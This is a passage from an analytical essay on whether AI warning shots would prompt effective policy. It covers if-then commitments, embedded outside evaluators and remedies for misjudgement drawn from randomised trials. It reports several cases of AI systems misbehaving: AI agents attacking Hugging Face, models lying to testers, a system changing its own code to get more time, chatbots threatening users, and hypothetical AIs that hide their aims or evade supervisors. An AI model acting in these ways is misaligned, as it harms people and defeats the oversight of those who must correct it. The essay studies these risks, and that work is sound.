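Shah is more worried about governments. If AI speeds up AI research, he expects it to speed up safety research too, because the two kinds of work are similar. Governing is different, and officials may be unable or unwilling to use AI for it. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that Shah expects such an acceleration to take years rather than months, which would give governments some time.

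Shah thinks there is work to do in the meantime. *rohin shah on agi safety* quotes him as saying that his team usually plans for problems between three months and five years away. He thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about whether AI would take over, and that the best remedy is scientific evidence on that question. Such evidence would support whichever side is right, so it could also calm people who worry too much.

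### Eight conditions for an effective warning

In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to prompt an effective response. They applied these conditions to several possible events and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that works.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be frightening and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. AI would probably also help develop the vaccine, so people might want more AI. Military uses of AI have spread gradually, and generals see them as a reason to invest.

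Cyberattacks on essential services vary more in how much attention they get. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 other hackers broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and the White House got involved when queues formed for petrol. Attention seems to depend more on how much an attack disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is.

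The framework leaves AI systems that act on their own for later research. The table's judgements about Hugging Face therefore do not come from the framework, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Condition | What it requires | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | It leaves enough time to respond | Unclear, since nobody knows how much time is left |
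| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Mostly unmet: daily life went on, and most people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Partly met: the attack was brief, but details came out over months |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what the audience thought plausible | Met for much of the public, but not for researchers who had predicted such behaviour |
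| Attributed | People see AI as the cause | Met: OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly met: company leaders asked for a slower pace, but President Trump refused |
| Response available | Advocates have a suitable policy ready | Partly met: proposals for audits existed, but no agreed plan for a binding limit |

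The attack was unusually easy to attribute to AI, whereas a pandemic probably would not be. It failed as a warning mainly because few people felt its effects. An event that disrupted millions of lives would make a stronger impression, but it would also require a more capable or more widely used AI, so there might be less time left to respond.

If each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of being true of an event, and they were independent, all eight would hold only 17% of the time (0.8^8). But there may be several events, and with five independent ones, the chance that at least one met every condition would be about 60%. Neither assumption of independence is realistic. People who dismissed one event because they saw AI as a race would probably dismiss the next for the same reason, so five events may raise the chance much less than five independent ones would.

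The framework also assumes its inventors' view of what makes a response effective. They want people to turn against AI development, so they count a government response that strengthens defences as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, would call that a success. The conditions help assess whether an event will lead to a halt, but they can't show that a halt is the right response.

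### Early failures that look harmless

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition does no serious harm, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a small fault that engineers quickly repaired. A promise to worry after a warning shot may therefore be circular, since the person may count an event as a warning shot only if it worries him.

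Gwern's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney in early 2023. It threatened users, and many found this funny because it plainly couldn't carry out its threats. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, people shared jokes and songs about it, and later threats from other chatbots were no longer news. Gwern compares this with a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. The adult laughs because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has similar reason to be confident about AI.

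Near misses can reassure people in the same way. Gwern notes that some people treat the Cold War's nuclear close calls as evidence that the danger was never great, since no war followed. But governments did learn from the closest call, the Cuban missile crisis. The next year, in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The crisis had lasted thirteen days and terrified both leaders, so hardly anyone could mistake it for a small technical fault. Gwern is probably right that people won't automatically draw the right lesson from a mild warning, but wrong to conclude that there can be no warning shots.

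*The Lemoine Effect*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the same concern becomes reasonable, according to the essay, people have already learned to think it foolish. The essay is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed for claiming in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

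This is habituation. The normalisation of deviance happens within an organisation, whereas the Lemoine effect can influence a whole society, including people who have never seen an AI fail. The essay gives several examples of behaviour that people once expected to cause alarm. AI models have lied to researchers during tests, and one system tried to change its own code to get more time for a task, but neither drew much public reaction.

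The essay goes too far in saying that this happens to all alarms. Anthropic started a research programme on the possible welfare of AI models in 2025, three years after Lemoine's claim, so ridicule had not ended interest in the subject. Engagious's conservative groups were also more receptive once the warning described a real attack. People can reconsider a concern they have dismissed if the new evidence is clearly different from the old.

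### Why a warning needs an audience that understands it

The founder of PauseAI US, a group that wants to pause frontier AI development, has imagined how people might interpret an AI disaster as it happened. In this scenario, an AI that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has concluded that this will reduce suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest.

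She contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She already knew why many linguists thought a computer could not learn language this way, and what it would mean if they were wrong. When she saw a computer hold a conversation, she understood at once that AI was advancing faster than she had expected, and within months she had left her job in another field. Millions of people saw the same chatbot without reacting like this. She concludes that campaigners must explain the danger before a disaster, just as they would have to if no disaster were coming.

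Hers is a single, unusual case, but research on other disasters supports her. In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events and found that their effect on policy depends a great deal on whether organised groups are ready to use them. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for about fourteen years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, partly because much of the work on it was already done.

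Without such preparation, people may learn nothing from a shock, or learn the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the same website as *The Lemoine Effect*, gives the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some experts had warned before 2020 that such work could start a pandemic. The mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory could have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. But most of this research was continuing in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. A prepared group can use a shock to pursue its own goal, whether or not the evidence supports that goal. In the essay's other example, some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used the attacks to do so although Iraq was largely unconnected with them.

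People are especially likely to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster if it involves AI, according to the essay. A superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a biological weapon, companies could blame bad users and say that the world needed better AI to defend itself. That might be a sound response to terrorism, but it would do nothing about an AI that nobody could control.

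### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Some problems might never produce a warning that a leader could understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see or understand it, and illegible otherwise. He expects leaders to hold back an AI while legible problems are unsolved, and to release it once those seem solved, even if illegible ones remain.

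A persuasive AI could cause an illegible problem. Suppose people increasingly ask AI systems for moral advice, and the systems give arguments that are convincing but wrong. Nobody would die and no computer would break down, so there would be no accident to investigate. The people affected would say they had learned something. Even a government that responded to every visible failure would miss this problem.

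Dai concludes that solving a legible problem could do harm. If leaders are waiting only for the legible problems to be solved, solving one brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai thinks it is more useful to make illegible problems legible, and that doing so is almost as good as solving them.

Commenters doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they could see. One wrote that people with the right incentives can be amazingly bad at noticing obvious problems. Another recalled that in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a fault that was very easy to understand, and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI.

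This objection weakens the case for waiting, because even a clear danger may not stop anyone. But it also weakens Dai's claim that solving legible problems does harm. If a company will release its AI whether or not it has solved a problem, solving the problem makes the AI safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument is strongest for a company that would delay a release to fix a known problem but wouldn't look for hidden ones. Solving a visible problem may also teach researchers something they need to solve a hidden one, as Christiano has argued.

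### Promises to act at a stated threshold

An if-then commitment could avoid some of these difficulties. If a company says in advance which test result would make it stop, it can't so easily decide afterwards that the result was unimportant. Deciding early may also reduce motivated reasoning, just as reading the evidence before knowing their side helped students in the mock lawsuits. A sceptic can accept such a promise too, because the company gives up little if the dangerous capability never appears.

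Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted AI systems into levels of danger modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A system would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to provide stronger security and safeguards for each higher level, and to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't provide them in time.

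The policy did have an effect in May 2025, when Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic acted before it was certain, as such a policy should make a company do, but adding safeguards to a product is much cheaper than stopping work on the next one.

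Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause. According to 80,000 Hours, the word "commitment" also mostly disappeared from the new version, and Anthropic's justification for the new version was related to one Shah had given in his interview two months earlier.

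Shah's reason was that the best precautions change as research advances. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to train AI models on AI safety papers so the models could help with safety research. Many now want to leave those papers out, partly because a model with harmful aims could learn from them how to avoid detection. A company that had promised to include them would now have to break its promise or do something it thought harmful. Shah also thought such promises don't bind a company, since Anthropic had already softened the wording of the first version of its policy. He trusted Google's policy more because Google had avoided the word "commit" from the start.

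His reason explains why a company might revise its list of precautions, but not why its promise to pause should depend on how far ahead it is. Grace's arms-race game explains that condition better. A developer who would stop only if her rivals did has no reason to promise to stop alone, however dangerous she thinks AI is. A company can still show restraint without such a promise, as Anthropic did when it delayed training a new model in November 2026, nine months after giving up its own. But outsiders could not have predicted that delay or insisted on it.

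Another problem with thresholds is that the company usually runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Wiblin asked Shah about a complaint from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who suspects that companies raise the threshold for what counts as dangerous whenever a model gets close to it. Shah said that his company's safety reports mainly record its decision that a model is safe, and don't give enough detail for outsiders to check that decision.

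Shah himself sets the threshold well below the level he considers dangerous. With that margin, a test on last month's model gives reasonable assurance about this month's, because abilities improve fairly smoothly. He makes an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, which can differ greatly from one version to the next after small changes in training. A safety margin based on ability would not reveal such a change.

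### Which causes weaken as AI improves

Waiting works better if the causes of misjudgement weaken as AI improves. The table shows the change that the evidence on each cause suggests, but researchers have measured few of these changes directly.

| Cause | As AI improves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what AI can do | Weaker | People can try the systems themselves. |
| Not knowing how AI might escape control | Uncertain | Tests and incidents provide evidence, but more capable systems may hide more. |
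| Inattention | Weaker at first, then uncertain | Concern jumped after ChatGPT, but much better models did not raise it further. |
| Judging by remembered examples | Uncertain | An accident is a memorable example of danger, but every uneventful release is an example of safety. |
| Straight-line forecasting | Stronger while growth is exponential | The gap between the straight line and the curve widens, unless forecasters learn from their mistakes. |
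| Thinking that nobody else is worried | Weaker | Polls and public warnings tell people what others think. |
| Motivated reasoning | Uncertain | People have more at stake, but it is unclear whether larger stakes cause more bias. |
| Competition between developers | Uncertain | It depends on whether they come to fear the danger more than they want the prize. |
| Habituation | Stronger between accidents | Each failure that does no harm makes the next one less surprising. |
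| Seeing AI as a race | Stronger | An advance looks like a reason to hurry, whichever country makes it. |
| Party loyalty | Probably stronger | Parties tend to take sides as an issue becomes more important. |

The causes most likely to weaken are those that keep people from knowing how capable AI is and that others are worried about it. The causes that affect what people conclude from this knowledge are the most likely to strengthen. So people will probably agree that AI is powerful well before they agree that it is dangerous or on what to do about it. The number of causes in each group doesn't matter much, because one strong cause could outweigh several weak ones. For example, if competition alone were enough to keep developers from stopping, removing every other cause would change little.

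### How far AI advances while a law is on its way

Even people who respond well to a warning need time. Suppose that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, and that a government needs 24 months after a warning to pass a law and put it into effect. Task length would double six times in those 24 months, a 64-fold increase. If AI could do 16-hour tasks at the time of the warning, it could do 1,024-hour tasks by the time the law took effect, which is about six months of full-time work.

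This doesn't mean that the danger would be 64 times as great. Task length measures what AI can do, but the danger also depends on what AI is inclined to do, what people let it control and how well they can defend themselves. A probability that starts above about 1.6% can't grow 64-fold without passing 100%. The danger might hardly change over six doublings if AI still lacked some essential ability, or it might jump during a single doubling if AI became able to evade the people supervising it.

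The factor is useful for showing how early a warning has to come. If a system capable of catastrophe can do tasks *G* times as long as the one that gave the warning, and task length doubles every *D* months, there are *D* × log₂*G* months to respond. When *D* is four and *G* is eight, that is 12 months. With the same doubling time, a law that took 24 months would need a warning from a system whose tasks were at most one sixty-fourth as long as those of the dangerous one. The commenter who feared that an AI Chernobyl would come too late was in effect arguing that *G* is small.

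Real delays vary widely. The US Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and it gave owners of some older tankers until 2015 to replace them. The EU's AI Act came into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and lawmakers had to add rules for the kind of model behind it. The US Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it drew on proposals that officials had made beforehand.

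A company can stop training within a day, which supports if-then commitments. The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete may change. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow by a factor of about 11 in two years. If AI began to do most AI research, task length could grow by a factor of far more than 64 in the same period.

### When waiting can work

Waiting is reasonable when a problem with AI appears while people can still recover from the harm, and when decision-makers can recognise the problem and trace it to AI. They must also have time to act before a more dangerous system arrives, and must not expect to lose so much to competitors that they choose not to act. Many harms from AI probably meet these conditions. If chatbots give bad medical advice, doctors will notice, companies can correct the chatbots, and society will survive the delay. The harm from an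 AI that hides its aims until it can't be stopped would meet almost none of them.

Whether waiting is better than acting now depends heavily on the chance of a useful warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster, with a loss of 1,000 units, unless people take a precaution that uses up 20. Anyone who takes the precaution now loses 20 for certain. Anyone who waits loses 20 if the danger is real and a warning comes in time, 1,000 if the danger is real and no useful warning comes, and nothing if there is no danger. If *w* is the chance of a useful warning when the danger is real, the average loss from waiting is 0.1 × (20*w* + 1,000 × (1 − *w*)). This is less than 20 only if *w* is above about 82%.

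If the chance of disaster is below 2%, waiting has the lower expected loss for any *w* above zero. A sceptic and a worried person can therefore both be rational and disagree about whether to wait, even if they agree about how likely a useful warning is.

A small amount of preparation can make waiting better than taking the full precaution now. Suppose that *w* is 50%, so the average loss from waiting is 51 units. If drafting a law, agreeing on thresholds and explaining the danger takes one unit and raises *w* to 90%, the average loss falls to about 13, including the preparation. That is less than the 20 units the full precaution takes. But the result depends on how bad the disaster would be. If the loss from the disaster were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, preparing and then waiting would lead to an average loss of about 103, and taking the full precaution now would be better.

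## Corrections aimed at each cause and how well they work

A remedy that works can show what caused the misjudgement. Officials who take AI risk more seriously after someone explains it to them probably lacked information. But if engineers grow more worried only after selling their shares, a lack of information was not the main problem. Randomised trials are the best way to test this, because the people who receive the remedy then differ from the others only by chance.

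Whether a remedy works is imperfect evidence about the cause it targets, because it may succeed for a different reason than its inventor supposed, or fail because it was too weak. Almost all the good trials come from outside AI, so how far they apply depends on how similar their situations are to those in AI.

### Telling officials what they don't know

In one of the best trials of briefing officials, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Informing a mayor made the town 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. At least some mayors had apparently not used them because they didn't know about the research.

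Officials would find a briefing on AI risk harder to act on. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have few opponents. A minister who hears about AI risk gets a disputed estimate and a choice of costly policies, several of which a powerful industry will oppose. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with officials and AI. The Harvard audience's estimates rose after one evening, but the study did not track what audience members did later.

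Demonstrations might persuade more people than briefings, because officials can see what a system does. But the presenter chooses what to show. A video of an AI breaking into a computer looks the same whether the AI succeeds every time or once in fifty attempts, so an honest presenter would also report the failures. Even then, officials mainly learn what AI can do today, which optimists and pessimists seldom disagree about.

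Regular incident reports would make officials less dependent on whatever reaches the news. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations. The rule cut those suppliers' violations by 30–44%, perhaps because they feared complaints. The study did not measure whether customers judged the danger any better.

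People disagree about what counts as an AI incident, whereas water law defines a violation precisely. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's definition includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count under that part.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) credits outside evaluators' reports with raising public awareness of AI's dangers, but cites no surveys from before and after the reports. The polls of March and September 2026 found almost no change in how many Americans expected AI to harm their daily lives, which suggests that any effect on general opinion was small.

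### Training people to forecast

The US intelligence agencies sponsored one of the most thorough trials of remedies for bias. From 2011, five university teams competed to forecast political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how one team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned most of its volunteers to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others worked in groups whose members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning.

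The table gives the second year's average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question. Zero is a perfect score, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every question to get each score.

| Condition | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 | 56% |
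| Alone, with training | 0.36 | 58% |
| Team, no training | 0.32 | 60% |
| Team, with training | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 69% |

Over four years of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 6–12%. Teamwork improved scores more, so some of the forecasters' errors probably came from missing information, which their teammates supplied, and not only from bias.

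The project put the best 2% of the first year's participants, the superforecasters, together in elite teams. Their advantage came from both talent and teamwork, so a ministry can't expect to reproduce it by training its existing staff. Luck alone doesn't explain the advantage, because lucky forecasters would have dropped back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters did not.

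These results are difficult to apply to AI catastrophe. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A question about the year 2100 is more than 250 times as far off as the average one, and nobody will score it in time for the forecaster to learn from the result. The volunteers also had at least a bachelor's degree, and Mellers and colleagues describe them in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) as above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

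Scores are also a weak test of forecasts about rare events. Suppose a hundred independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score even though his estimates were ten times too low.

Choosing the reference class may be the greatest difficulty. The training teaches people to look for similar events, but the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk disagreed about what AI resembles. Even superforecasters, who are among the most skilled forecasters, underestimated AI's progress. Good forecasting habits improve judgement when the past is a reliable guide, but forecasters can't use them to determine when that is the case.

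### Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing a customer. Auditors charged about $500 on average, but doing the work properly cost roughly $800 at many plants, so some auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

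*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for it, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the technicians' earned more.

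Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures lay just below it. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical plant lies from the average). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

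Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly at plants that neither chose nor paid them, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the result. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and occasional checks would do little if auditors could still win next year's contract by being lenient.

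The trial is strong evidence that incentives distort what people report, but weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. An evaluator who has convinced herself that a client is trustworthy might respond less to spot checks, especially if the checkers share her assumptions.

### How AI's new evaluators compare

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic did so first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have office space and can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. They can't see customer data, legally privileged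 information or the models' architecture.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Gujarat's reform with what the two AI companies have arranged.

| | Gujarat's reform | AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, by lot | The AI company |
| Who pays? | A common fund, at a fixed rate | It varies: METR takes no payment, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
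| Who checks the auditor? | Independent technicians repeat 20% of the readings | No known system of repeat assessments |
| What does the auditor examine? | A fixed list of pollutants | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree on |
| Who gets the findings? | The regulator | The company and, after any redactions, often the public |
| What can follow a bad report? | A fine or closure | Embarrassment, or changes the company chooses to make |

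METR comes closest to independence. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organization accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR still needs the companies' goodwill, because a company that dislikes its reports could decline to invite it back. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

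Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks for Anthropic, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

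OpenAI's evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and they can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. This falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Apollo's terms show how such limits could hide a problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing but not how serious it was. Mowshowitz also complains that none of the four assessments checks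 whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Outside reviewers do sometimes give AI companies unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This is encouraging, but a single critical review can't show how many problems reviewers miss, which the technicians' repeat visits in Gujarat did measure.

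Repeat inspections work for pollution because two inspectors can take the same kind of sample from the same chimney. AI evaluators have no equally reliable measurement to compare. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make test results informative about how a model behaves in other settings. Two teams might disagree without either being wrong, but repeat assessments would still show how much the findings depend on who does the work.

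A state could adopt more of Gujarat's design by law. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to catch a bad auditor, but it doesn't stop a company from picking the most lenient one. To prevent that, the state would have to assign the auditors and collect their fees from the industry as a whole.

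### Making it costly to hide a danger

Gujarat's plants had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. Without a regulator, a lawsuit may be the main threat an AI company faces. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The courts have yet to test these allegations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that state attorneys general had already obtained safety commitments from OpenAI on decisions such as how to supervise a model and when to resume training.

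The threat of a lawsuit changes behaviour, but it doesn't always improve safety. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared patients in American military hospitals, where serving soldiers can't sue over their treatment but their relatives can. Doctors spent about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did not fare measurably worse. The extra treatment given to patients who could sue seems to have protected the doctors more than the patients. An AI company might likewise respond to liability by writing longer safety reports without making its systems safer.

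Lawsuits may do more good by exposing what a company knew. If California's case reveals internal messages from before July, outsiders could learn whether OpenAI's managers ignored warnings, which would call for stronger incentives, or never received them, which would call for better reporting inside the company.

Employees can reveal such things sooner if they dare. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large corporate frauds in the United States. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where staff who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, and 14% in other industries. The comparison wasn't randomised, and health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs or seen their duties change.

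OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, evaluators learn less from staff who think they could be fired for talking to them.

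California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to act. It does not list private evaluators among these recipients, so an OpenAI employee might have clearer protection when reporting a danger to the attorney general than when answering a question from Apollo's on-site staff.

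### Agreeing on the question before seeing the answer

After a test of a new AI model, people can stress whichever result suits their view. One remedy for this framing is to decide before the test what each result would mean. In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large trials of treatments for heart disease that a US government institute had funded. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Later researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of their 25 trials found a benefit.

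Apparently, many earlier researchers had looked at several outcomes and stressed the one that came out well. But this is a comparison over time, and other things had changed too. Doctors already had better treatments by 2000, for example, so new ones had less room to improve on them.

If-then commitments apply the same idea to AI companies, but a company can rewrite its promise. Governments could also write down, before an evaluator tests a new model, which results would lead them to delay its release and which would reassure them. They could still change their minds afterwards, but they would have to explain why in public.

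Forecasting tournaments do something similar for public debate. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents them as a way to make debates more transparent, because people with opposing views answer the same questions and are scored by the same rule. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried this and found few questions that were both important to the dispute and likely to resolve soon. Agreeing on the questions can therefore expose excuses without leading the two sides to agree.

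Agreeing on a survey question in advance does not fix bad wording. METR argued in its criticism of Anthropic's risk report that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A company could make bad wording less likely by letting a critic help write the questions.

Asking people in advance would also test their judgement directly. A pollster could ask legislators what they would think if an AI escaped from a test and attacked another company, then ask them again if it happened. If a legislator had said that such an event would alarm her, but then dismissed it as one more reason to beat China, her answers would show that her frame changed how she interpreted the evidence.

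### Causes without a tested remedy

Briefings, forecasting training and independent auditing have all worked in randomised trials, though none of the trials concerned AI catastrophe. The evidence for whistleblower rewards and for questions fixed in advance comes from weaker comparisons. Listing the weaknesses in one's own case reduced motivated reasoning among students but not among practising lawyers, who resemble AI developers more closely.

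Competition between developers has no tested remedy, because nobody can run an experiment that binds half the world's AI companies to an agreement and leaves the others to race. Outside evaluators might help, though not mainly by correcting beliefs. If each company could trust a report that its rivals had slowed down, a developer willing to slow down only if they did could do so. In early 2026 METR tested a small part of this by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the exercise assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies and did not verify any agreement to slow down.

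There is also no proven way to stop an organisation from getting used to warning signs, or to keep voters from following their party. Where evidence about future AI is still missing, only research can supply it.

Governments could test the auditing remedy on AI itself by comparing individual assessments. A regulator could assign some of them to evaluators by lot, let the companies choose evaluators for the rest, and have a second team repeat a fifth of each kind without warning. If the second team found more missed dangers where the company had chosen the evaluator, the choice was probably distorting the results. Comparing whole companies would provide less data. Six companies can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if the three with independently assigned auditors all did better than the other three, this would happen by luck one time in 20.
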